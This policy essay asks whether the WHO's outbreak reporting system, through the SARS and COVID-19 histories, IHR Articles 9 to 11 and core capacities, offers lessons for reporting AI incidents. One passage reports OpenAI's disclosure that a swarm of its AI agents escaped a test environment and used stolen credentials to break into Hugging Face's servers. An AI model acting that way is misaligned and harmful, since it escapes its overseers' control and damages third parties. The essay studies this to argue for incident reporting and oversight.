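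*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that the British government planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to AI incidents. Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a proposed clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

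A power to inspect would not by itself bring in reports. *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists ten gaps in British policy, with the lack of legal powers over model access separate from the lack of mandatory incident reporting. An inspector can examine a model after someone raises the alarm, but a reporting duty obliges the developer to raise it.

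The EU's AI Act already requires developers to report incidents, so the European Commission's AI Office could build a contact point on those reports. It would first have to settle whether it or the national government reports an incident, since one in France could concern both. In the United States, a federal contact point would need California to pass on the reports that its law requires, much as Australia's Focal Point depends on the states and territories.

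A national cybersecurity agency would be a sensible place to report stolen model weights or an AI-run intrusion, but it would be less suited to signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users or a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. Any host will know its own field best, as the health ministries' trouble with radiation shows. Some countries have dealt with this by building the Focal Point from several ministries. Halabi gave El Salvador and the United States as examples, and thought that putting health, agriculture and defence officials in one body would shorten delays. AI incidents may need this arrangement more than outbreaks do, because national security agencies will often hold the evidence, and few Focal Points in the survey by Anema and colleagues received data from those agencies.

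### What the network of AI institutes does

The institutes already have an international network, set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members chose the new name at a meeting in San Diego to reflect a sharper focus on measurement, and the United Kingdom became coordinator.

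According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, they showed each other testing tools and discussed how to evaluate AI agents. They also completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting a model to show its full abilities and making results comparable.

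This work would help governments agree on what a dangerous capability is, but it does not include sending or receiving incident warnings. The original mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes mentioned sharing relevant research results "as appropriate", which is much weaker than a duty to report within a day. China is not a member, so a warning to Beijing would have to go through bilateral links. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China.

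The network would also need rules on confidentiality before members could exchange warnings. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as ways around a model's safeguards. A warning about a newly found weakness might have to include those details. The IHR restrict what WHO may share from a notification before it declares an emergency, yet many Focal Points still worry about confidentiality.

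Contact points could be useful without an international body above them. Nearly three quarters of Focal Points sometimes or often deal directly with their counterparts abroad, and ten AI institutes that already know each other could do the same. Somebody would still have to keep the contact list up to date. The IHR require every Focal Point to confirm its contact details each year, but in 2022 only 74% did.

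## Why have outbreaks been reported late?

Alerts about an outbreak can be delayed at three points. Doctors may not recognise the outbreak, officials may recognise it but tell nobody abroad, and WHO may hear of it but wait before declaring an emergency, as it did for more than four months during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Laboratories and trained staff can help doctors recognise an outbreak sooner, but officials who stay silent already know about it and may have strong reasons not to report it.

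### SARS, November 2002 to April 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan on 16 November 2002. For some weeks officials did not know what the disease was, so they had little to hide. *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Peterson, 2008) gives a day-by-day chronology based on a report by the US Congress's audit office. On 27 November a Canadian system that scans the news sent WHO Chinese press reports of unusual infections in Guangdong province, but its analysts had translated only some of the headlines. WHO asked the Chinese health ministry about the outbreaks on 5 and 11 December. On 12 December the ministry replied, perhaps honestly, that it had found 23 cases of influenza, a normal pattern for the season.

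By late January the ministry knew more, as the political scientist Yanzhong Huang describes in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Experts sent to the city of Heyuan on 2 January diagnosed a viral infection, and a ministry team reached Guangzhou, the provincial capital, on 20 January. After investigating more cases in Zhongshan, the experts sent the province a report marked "top secret", on 27 January by Huang's account and on 23 January by Peterson's. The report went unopened for three days because no official with the right clearance was available. The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but few staff saw it because most were on holiday for the Chinese New Year. The secrecy marking also kept the report from other provinces and from neighbouring Hong Kong. Under Chinese rules an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so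 a doctor or journalist who disclosed it earlier risked punishment.

On 8 February a text message about a "fatal flu" began to spread in Guangzhou, and people forwarded it more than 125 million times in three days. On 10 February WHO's Beijing office received an email about an outbreak with more than 100 deaths and asked the ministry about it. Officials in Guangdong announced 305 cases and five deaths the next day, 87 days after the first patient fell ill. Accounts differ on whether the ministry told WHO before being asked. In Peterson's chronology, the ministry confirmed the outbreak only after WHO asked, but Huang writes that it informed WHO around 7 February.

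Authorities continued to restrict information after the announcement. Officials said they had the disease under control, and on 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped press coverage again. On 21 February Liu Jianlun, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong, checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong, where he infected at least 16 guests on his floor. *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*, an article in WHO's *Bulletin*, traces some 4,000 cases and 550 deaths outside mainland China and Taiwan to that visit. One of the guests took the virus to Hanoi. Vietnam's government reported the case to WHO as soon as doctors identified it, on 26 February, and asked for help. When WHO alerted the world on 12 March, it knew of 55 cases. A month later there were about 3,000 in 20 countries, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003).

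China's government admitted only in late March that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong. On 2 April, after a briefing from the health ministry, the cabinet declared the disease under "effective control". At the time, Beijing's city government was hiding cases from the party leadership, and the capital's military hospitals were withholding their figures from the ministry. On 9 April *Time* magazine reported that Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, had accused the health minister of lying. The party ordered full disclosure on 18 April and dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing two days later.

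The 1969 rules did not cover SARS, so China had no duty under them to notify WHO. China's own law on infectious diseases did not list the illness either, so local officials had no legal obligation to report it. Huang writes that they preferred not to because the provincial government worried about the local economy, the National People's Congress was about to meet in March to install a new government, and officials at every level feared that bad news from their area would keep them from being promoted. He adds that officials in any country would feel some of the same pressures. The information was therefore held up at several points inside China before anyone had to decide what to tell WHO, and a rule that binds only the national government cannot make it report what it has not heard. Ignorance also played a part, since the secret report did not mention that the disease seemed to be contagious.

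### COVID-19, December 2019 to January 2020

By 2019 China had better surveillance and a legal duty to report. Its influenza network alone grew from 63 laboratories in 2005 to 441 in 2009, according to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*. The fullest account of what happened in Wuhan comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outside reviewers whom WHO's Director-General appointed at the request of the World Health Assembly. Most of the dates below are from its *COVID-19* (2021).

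| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 | Earliest admission date in the group of patients among whom later tests confirmed 41 cases |
| 24 December | Doctors send a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who is not responding to treatment |
| 27 December | A hospital reports several unexplained pneumonias to the district disease control centre |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to the city's hospitals |
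| 31 December | A business news site reports on one of the notices, the commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases, and WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO's regional office asks China for more information |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome |
| 3 January | WHO requests verification under the IHR, and China briefs WHO on 44 cases |
| 5 January | Chinese scientists submit a complete genome to a public database, and WHO alerts all governments |
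| 11 January | The genome becomes public |

The entry for 27 December comes from the Chinese government's white paper on the pandemic, which *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises.

WHO heard of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December, and none was a notification from Beijing. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the press reports and wrote to WHO, a machine translation of the news story appeared on ProMED, an outbreak-news email service, and WHO's own office in China noticed the Wuhan bulletin. WHO was slow to make this clear. Its first public timeline, in April 2020, said that Wuhan's health commission had reported cases on 31 December but not how WHO had learned of them. After WHO revised the timeline, the South China Morning Post reported that Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies director, had said the Chinese authorities made contact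 immediately when WHO asked them to verify the report.

Whether China met its deadlines depends on when one starts counting. The rules allow 24 hours for a first reply, and China briefed WHO on the day of the formal verification request but two days after the first request for information. If the ministry in Beijing learned of the cluster on 31 December, it had until 3 January to assess and report it. If the briefing counts as a notification, China may have kept to the letter of the rules while telling the world very little.

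Three other points remain in dispute. Taiwan's government later said its email had hinted at spread between people by mentioning that the patients were in isolation, while WHO maintained that the email only asked for information. The second dispute is over when officials knew that the virus was spreading between people. The Panel thinks there were signs by the end of December that it probably was, but no proof. Chinese experts confirmed this on television only on 20 January, and critics suspect that officials knew well before then. The third dispute is over the genome, which a government laboratory had almost complete nine days before any sequence was public. Under the 2005 rules, a state should send laboratory results where possible, but the rules do not mention genetic sequences. The delay mattered because other countries needed the sequence to make tests. WHO published a test protocol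 two days after the sequence was released, according to the Panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), and Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on the same day.

Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, sees the same cover-up and inaction as in 2003, with local leaders playing a larger part. On 3 January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. The Panel was gentler and said it did not aim to assign blame. Even so, its January 2021 statement that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully a year earlier had a "rocky reception" from Beijing, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

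WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak about two weeks after the first of those hospital admissions, whereas 87 days passed before China announced SARS. WHO found out this quickly in large part because doctors sent off samples, a reporter obtained a notice and software scanned the news. The Panel contrasts these fast sources with the slow, step-by-step handling of information under the IHR.

### What a report costs

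*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) describes late reporting as a commitment problem. Every country would be safer if all of them reported outbreaks immediately, and governments could encourage this by promising not to close their borders without good reason. But nothing forces them to keep this promise. Once a state has reported an outbreak, each of the others decides for itself how to react.

Outbreaks can cause large economic losses. During SARS, the number of hotel guests in China and visits to Beijing's main tourist sights both fell by 80%, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Estimates of the epidemic's total cost to the world economy range from $30 billion to $100 billion. After the West African Ebola epidemic, tourism fell across the whole of Africa, including in countries that had no cases.

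These losses come mostly from the disease and people's fear of it, so a government cannot avoid them by staying quiet if the outbreak spreads. China's losses in 2003 came after months of concealment and were probably larger because of it. But officials in Guangdong could not have known in January that this would happen. Many outbreaks die out, and a government that keeps quiet about one of those loses nothing.

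Health officials now most often cite the case of South Africa, which faced travel bans after reporting a new variant as the rules require. Scientists in southern Africa found a heavily mutated version of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had begun to stop flights, and within days the European Union's members, the United States and many others had barred most travellers from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. The American ban covered eight countries, several of which had not found a case, and lasted until 31 December. Dutch scientists found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant was already in Europe when the bans began. South Africa's foreign ministry said other governments were in effect punishing the country for its skill at detecting variants.

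South Africa reported quickly even though it had faced similar bans over an earlier variant a year before. Its scientists had become used to sharing their findings openly, and the country had little chance of keeping the variant secret because sequences from Botswana and Hong Kong were already in a public database.

The person who reports an outbreak may lose more than their country does. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists published in January 2026, quotes one who investigated cholera in a municipality that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another said that heads of office and politicians resisted declaring outbreaks because they feared losing credibility. Some of the Focal Points surveyed in 2019 had the same worries.

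### Do expected losses delay reports?

Interviews show that officials consider the drawbacks of reporting outbreaks, but other evidence is needed to show that these drawbacks affect what they do. Meningitis in Africa is a useful case because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. The drawbacks grew when an outbreak linked to the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, led to stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims from 1988. Reporting later brought help, when a new international scheme began to supply vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks after a large epidemic in 1996.

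*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) analyses reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. It uses a fixed-effects regression, which compares each country with itself over time and so controls for lasting differences such as geography. Fewer countries reported meningitis after 1988, and the drop was sharpest among those that had reported relatively few cases between 1966 and 1979. Once the vaccine scheme existed, more of the countries that had not been reporting began to do so. The paper concludes that in the long run incentives probably matter more to prompt reporting than help with surveillance. That is a strong claim to base on one disease, and some of the later increase in reporting may reflect more meningitis.

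*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) examines how quickly governments reported outbreaks of many diseases between 1996 and 2014. Reporting lags were significantly longer where a country was more exposed to trade and where its leaders faced more political opposition at home. Weak laboratories alone should not produce either pattern, and countries that trade a lot often have better laboratories. Exposure to trade is an indirect measure of fear, though, because it reflects how much a country stood to lose, not what its officials expected to happen. Worsnop concludes that building capacity is necessary but may not be enough.

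Some delays have more ordinary causes. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* (2026) covers 12,166 outbreaks of bird flu in Europe between 2006 and 2023. Governments report these under a separate system for animal diseases. They reported 74% within a week, but took more than 45 days to report 10%. Delays differed greatly between countries and varied with the day of the week, which looks more like office routine than concealment.

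### Did the 2005 rules make reporting faster?

Chan and colleagues (2010) made the first large attempt to measure these delays, using outbreaks that WHO reported between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to its first public report. Both times fell by 6% to 7% a year.

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru et al., 2016) extended the data to 347 outbreaks. The median delay was now 20 days before discovery and still 32 days before public notice. Progress had slowed to about 5.5% a year for discovery and 2.5% for public notice.

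They then compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the rules took effect. For discovery the hazard ratio was 1.84, meaning that on any given day an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to come to light than before. The paper calls this an 84% reduction in delay, which overstates it. If the daily chance of discovery stays constant during an outbreak, the delay falls by a little under half. For public notice the hazard ratio was only 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.49, so the data are consistent with no improvement.

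Even the faster discovery of outbreaks may have had little to do with the rules. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line, the improvement was largest for 2005 (a ratio of 2.01), two years before the rules applied. Some governments may have started to prepare as soon as they adopted the text. But SARS had frightened health ministries, and more people were using the internet every year, so discovery would probably have become faster anyway. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links shorter reporting lags to wider internet use and a freer press.

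The gap between discovery and public notice is the closest these data come to measuring how long outbreaks were kept quiet. Kluberg and colleagues sorted the outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was. In the least democratic group, the median time to discovery was 10 days and the median time to public notice was 32.5 days, a difference of 22.5 days. In the most democratic group, the medians were 17 and 23 days, a difference of 6 days. This contrast is only suggestive, because subtracting medians is a rough method and Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across all four groups. It is consistent with SARS, which Chinese experts identified as an unusual disease weeks before the public heard of it.

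Newer figures from Africa show the same pattern. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* examined 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and found that the time to detection fell while the time to notification rose. The study covers only three years, when African governments were receiving a lot of help with detection.

All these studies are biased in favour of the rules, because they include only outbreaks that became known to WHO and so miss any that a government successfully hid. They suggest that countries now find outbreaks sooner, but leave it doubtful that the duty to notify has made countries report them any faster.

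A duty to report AI incidents would do little on its own, because a company that admits to losing control of a model, or to the theft of its weights, can expect to lose customers and attract regulators, and its silence would often be hard to detect. Doctors like Jiang Yanyong can see an outbreak once patients fill hospital wards, but the theft of weights has no such visible effect. One remedy, as in the vaccine scheme for meningitis, is to give those who report something they need, such as technical help or a promise that other countries will not block their products without evidence. Regulators would also need ways to discover incidents themselves, including access to developers' security logs and legal protection for employees who speak up.

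## Can an international body act when a government stays silent?

Outbreaks are hard to keep secret because patients, doctors, journalists and neighbouring countries may talk about them. Articles 9, 10 and 11 of the IHR govern what WHO does when it hears of an outbreak from someone other than the government concerned, including how far it can press that government and what it can tell other countries.

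### Article 9: reports from anyone

Under Article 9, WHO assesses an unofficial report using ordinary epidemiological methods and passes the information to the state where the event is supposedly happening. Before acting on the report, WHO must consult that state and try to obtain verification. Because the article requires only an attempt, a government cannot block WHO by failing to answer.

WHO followed up rumours of outbreaks before it had this power. It set up a global surveillance system in 1997, and *Rumors of disease in the global village* describes the first two years. WHO circulated 246 outbreak reports in a weekly list and usually verified the important ones within 48 hours. It also looked into 69 events that it left off the list, mostly because they proved too minor. Four of those were unfounded, including two rumours of smallpox, and WHO could never settle another seven. So WHO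 could often get an answer even though no rule obliged governments to give one.

The 2005 revision gave a legal basis to what is now usually called event-based surveillance, which means looking for reports of unusual events rather than counting the cases of known diseases that clinics send in. WHO's Western Pacific office called it "rumour surveillance" when the office started it in 2004, with Japanese funding and one officer who scanned the media every day, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region*.

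One long-standing source is ProMED, the email service that carried a translated news story about Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Another is the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian system developed by WHO and Health Canada, which picked up early press reports of SARS. *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France*, a study of events from 2006, describes how GPHIN collected media reports around the clock in seven languages and filtered them with software, though human analysts still had to sort them.

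*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023), an account by WHO staff of their own work, names Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) as one of the main channels today. EIOS gathers news, social media posts, government web pages, blogs and messages from expert groups, and its language software helps analysts find the relevant items. WHO also receives alerts by email and shares an early warning system with the UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health, because many human diseases start in animals.

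An analyst compares each promising item with other reports and past trends, then may drop it, watch it for a week or two, or treat it as a signal that needs verifying. Hamblion and colleagues give an invented example in which an analyst finds a news article about unexpected deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of a country. The analyst suspects cholera, but cholera does not normally occur there, and the share of patients dying is high even for cholera. The analyst asks WHO's office in that country, which talks to the health ministry and confirms the report the next day. The Focal Point then sends a formal notification.

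That order of events makes it hard to tell how much WHO learns from unofficial sources, because an outbreak it first saw in a newspaper may be recorded as a government report. The most useful recent figures come from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas. In 2025 it analysed 2.1 million signals and identified 157 public health events, of which Focal Points had officially reported 78. About half came from other sources, and PAHO may have first heard of a larger share unofficially.

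Unofficial sources also seem to be faster. Between 1996 and 2006, outbreaks first reported by nongovernmental sources became public about 10 days earlier on average than those first reported by governments, according to *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*. The difference was not statistically significant, which the paper attributes to the small number of outbreaks. Governments were getting faster over the same years.

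### Article 10: asking the government

When a report suggests a possible international emergency, Article 10 obliges WHO to ask the state for verification and to tell it which reports WHO is trying to check. Within 24 hours, the state must send a first reply, even if only to acknowledge the request, and whatever public health information it has about the event.

In practice, WHO can ask less formally before it writes to the Focal Point. It has staff in 147 countries and territories, and it can approach other UN agencies and partner organisations that work there.

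WHO sent 255 verification requests in 2025, and states answered 61% of them within 24 hours. These figures come from WHO's report to the 2026 World Health Assembly, as summarised in Ramakrishnan's (2026) *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO did not explain what happened to the other 100 or so requests, including whether the states ever replied. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, also asked the Assembly for an explanation.

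Older regional figures are similar but rest on very few cases. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* counts 13 requests in the Western Pacific between September 2006 and January 2017 and finds evidence of a reply within a day for eight. In the Americas, PAHO (2021) reported on 12 events that came to light through the media in 2020 and 2021. Governments verified eight, half of them within a day and a half, though one took 28 days. Requests about the other four were still unanswered months later.

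A late reply does not prove that a government is hiding something. Wilson and colleagues found that many Focal Points need their superiors' approval before they can write to WHO. Baker and Fidler expected speed to depend more on local and regional health offices than on the national office that contacts WHO, and a Focal Point cannot describe an outbreak until the district does. Some requests may also go to the wrong person. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reported that only half of the Focal Points updated their contact details in 2023, and noted continuing delays in notification and verification.

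A government can reply quickly without being open. China replied promptly about Guangdong in December 2002 but blamed seasonal influenza. The 61% figure measures how promptly states reply, not how many replies are accurate or complete.

Before the 2024 amendments, Article 10 provided that if a state refused WHO's offer to help assess the danger, WHO "may" tell other states what it knew when the size of the risk justified doing so. In the European Commission's marked-up copy of the amendments, "should" replaces "may", so WHO now needs a reason not to warn other countries in such cases. The amendments made the same change to Article 8, under which governments consult WHO about events they need not report.

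This is a modest gain, because "should" is weaker than "shall", the word the IHR use for firm duties, and WHO must still take the reluctant state's views into account. Article 10 also sets no deadline for answering the offer. If a government neither accepts nor refuses, WHO must decide when silence amounts to a refusal. Under the amended text, the government can also ask for the information behind the offer, which takes more time. WHO can pass on only the information it has, and if the government has told it nothing, that may be little more than other countries could read in the press.

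The amended text is in force for 184 of the 197 States Parties so far, according to WHO's slide presentation *Update from the World Health Organization*.

### Article 11: what WHO can pass on

WHO's general duty under Article 11 is to send all states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. There is an important exception for information that a government has volunteered, whether by notifying WHO of an event, consulting it, or reporting a risk found abroad. WHO may use this to assess the event and to help, but it cannot make it generally available to other states without agreement unless at least one of these conditions holds:

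- The Director-General has declared a PHEIC.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the state cannot carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for international control measures immediately.

WHO must consult the state before it shares information about an event with other governments. It can then also inform the public, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account.

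The exception does not extend to reports from unofficial sources. A government that reports an event early therefore has more say over what other countries learn than one that waits for the press to report it. This gives governments a small incentive to report first, but it does not reassure every Focal Point, and reporting first still risks travel bans. In *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, Phelan and Gostin (2025) list the failure to clarify the rules on travel restrictions as one of the gaps in the 2024 amendments, and they think it could delay reporting.

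People who tip off WHO get weaker protection than governments do. Article 9 requires WHO to share the information it receives with states, and lets it keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor like Li Wenliang, whom the Wuhan police reprimanded for warning colleagues, would have to trust WHO to decide that keeping his name confidential was justified.

WHO shares information mainly through the Event Information Site, which is open to Focal Points, authorised WHO staff and some international organisations, and the Disease Outbreak News, which anyone can read on WHO's website. In 2025 WHO substantiated 396 of the 472 events it assessed and posted updates on the closed site about 88 events, so other governments did not see most confirmed events there, presumably because many were too local to concern them. In 2023 the site covered 47 events in single countries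 and the public bulletin covered 51, so governments did not get a much longer list than the public.

### The limits of asking

Almost every step depends on the government that WHO is questioning. Its Focal Point answers the request, its ministry talks to WHO's local office, and experts need its consent to enter the country. Hamblion and colleagues stress that WHO can use its local staff and networks to check a signal and report on an event while it waits for an official reply. This is an advantage over an organisation with no one in the country, but WHO's staff work with the health ministry every day, and an office that published what the ministry had denied could find its other work much harder.

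### Who could raise the alarm about AI?

The nearest AI equivalent of EIOS is the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to find, summarise and label news stories about incidents and hazards. An entry it included in August 2026 shows what scanning produces without verification. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the developer of ChatGPT dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. A reader concerned about safety might well want to know this, but it is a company reorganisation, and a WHO analyst would probably have filed it as background. The OECD says the monitor's information does not represent its official views. It also has no power to make a government or a company confirm or deny a story, so it can do roughly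 what WHO did under Article 9 but not what WHO does under Article 10.

Security researchers can test systems that are open to the internet, as they did at Moltbook, but they cannot see a model that a developer runs only on its own servers. Journalists can report on those models only if someone inside talks to them. The victims of an AI incident may also have evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. An intrusion like this can leave traces on the victim's machines as well as the developer's. If the agents had done something equally alarming without leaving OpenAI's network, outsiders would have had nothing to examine.

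Outside evaluators are the closest equivalent in AI to a WHO field team. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. This arrangement had the same weakness as WHO's, because METR was invited by the company it was investigating.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees of AI developers are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong, and a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 concerned what they may tell outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the material at issue had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

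Both sides gave their accounts a week later, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had heard he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to a letter from the three, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and warned that the way it had communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

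OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was. A developer has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker, and an evaluator does not need all of them.

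Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but on either one, OpenAI both invited the evaluator and decided what OpenAI staff could tell it. The company had also fired researchers over alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported in 2024 that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both of whom had worked on safety, and that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Neither case proves that OpenAI punished anyone for reporting a danger, but an employee deciding whether to call an evaluator will probably think of both.

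A law could settle most of the two sides' disagreement in advance by naming the bodies that employees may contact about a suspected incident, listing what they may disclose, and forbidding dismissal for using that route properly. It should also reverse the rule in Article 9, so that the receiving body protects a source's identity unless there is a good reason to reveal it. Far fewer people at an AI company could know about a given incident than there are doctors in a city, so an employer could guess the source more easily.

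An AI version of Article 10 would need one more step than the health rule. A national AI contact point that received a query from abroad would have to put it to the developer, often without any power to compel an answer. The developer's first reply could be short, as first replies about outbreaks can be, but it should confirm that the company has preserved the relevant logs. A company's system may delete those logs within days, whereas patients and blood samples may still be there for a WHO team that arrives two weeks late.

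## What happens when a country cannot detect the danger itself?

A government can answer WHO promptly and honestly and still have nothing useful to report if nobody in the country has recognised the outbreak. To prevent this, the IHR require every state to build core capacities, which Annex 1 sets out in detail.

### What Annex 1 requires

Local health services must be able to notice illness or death above the usual level, report it immediately and begin preliminary control measures. Their reports should cover symptoms, laboratory results, case and death counts, and anything that affects how the disease spreads. Regional offices, which the annex calls the intermediate level, confirm these reports and pass urgent ones to the national ministry.

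The ministry must assess urgent reports within the 48-hour limit. It must also supply specialist staff, laboratory analysis and on-site help, and stay in contact with hospitals, airports and other ministries, all around the clock. The annex accepts analysis by "collaborating centres" too, so a country need not own every laboratory it uses. The airports, ports and land crossings that a state designates must meet separate requirements, such as arranging to isolate and treat sick travellers.

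In the European Commission's marked-up copy, the 2024 amendments also require states to be able to prevent health emergencies, give people access to the health services they need during them, and deal with misinformation. Regional offices must help local services with investigations, laboratory samples and supplies.

The Regulations gave each state two years to assess its existing capacities, and five years from the date the rules took effect there to build the rest. For most countries that meant June 2012. A state with a justified need and a plan could take two more years, and in exceptional circumstances the Director-General could grant up to another two, so for most countries the last extensions ran out in 2016. Missing the deadline carries no penalty, as with other obligations in the Regulations.

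### How countries score themselves

Every state must report to WHO on its capacities each year, according to WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting*. *Pandemic Preparedness*, a study of national plans in the Americas, reports that the form covers 15 capacities through 35 indicators. Officials rate their country from 1 to 5 on each indicator, and the software converts the ratings to percentages, so a 3 becomes 60%. Even the lowest rating becomes 20%, which overstates the capacities of the weakest countries.

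WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026) reports that 195 States Parties filed a self-assessment in 2025. WHO also supported 20 joint external evaluations that year, in which foreign experts and a country's own officials score the country together. These evaluations are voluntary, and at 20 a year, covering every country once would take about a decade.

In WHO's data for 2024, countries' self-reported scores averaged 64%, with China at 94% and Timor-Leste at 51%. Some scores are unstable. The Western Pacific average rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022 and fell to 66% in 2023, and *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* found that nine states' scores moved by at least ten percentage points. Laboratories and trained staff rarely appear or disappear that quickly, so some of the movement probably reflects changes in who filled in the form.

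Averages by income group come from the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile from public information. *Socioeconomic inequality and decomposition of core capacity in global health security* reports that in 2021 high-income countries averaged 50.7 out of 100, upper-middle-income countries 39.9 and low-income countries 26.4. The average for all 195 countries was 38.9. The index uses different questions from the governments' self-assessments, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but outsiders clearly rate national preparedness lower than governments do.

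### Did the scores predict anything?

COVID-19 tested the scores in nearly every country at once. *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19* compared countries' 2021 self-assessments with a measure of how well they coped with the pandemic. It used the 13 capacities related to infectious disease and left out the two for chemical and radiation accidents. As the title suggests, countries with higher scores did not do reliably better.

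*Learning from COVID-19*, a systematic review, found more support for the scores. Higher-scoring countries generally had fewer recorded cases, and their case numbers climbed more slowly, though the advantage faded over time. Some high-scoring countries still had high death rates. The review also links deaths and cases to scores for food safety and radiation emergencies, which could hardly have affected the spread of a respiratory virus. A likelier explanation is that well-run countries tend to score well on everything. Recorded cases are also an imperfect measure, because a country with good laboratories finds more of its infections.

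The scores measure a country's capacities, but outcomes in the pandemic also depended on how soon its leaders used them. The scores may still indicate whether a country can identify an unfamiliar disease. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gave itself 36% in 2022. *Advancing IHR capacities in the DRC* reports that its surveillance and laboratories both fell in the "limited" band. Its best score, 60%, was for coordination and the work of its National Focal Point, so it was better prepared to report an outbreak than to identify the disease.

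### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

Bundibugyo virus is one of several species of Ebola virus. It had caused two confirmed outbreaks before 2026, one in western Uganda in 2007 with 131 cases and one in Congo in 2012 with 62. No licensed vaccine or specific treatment exists for it.

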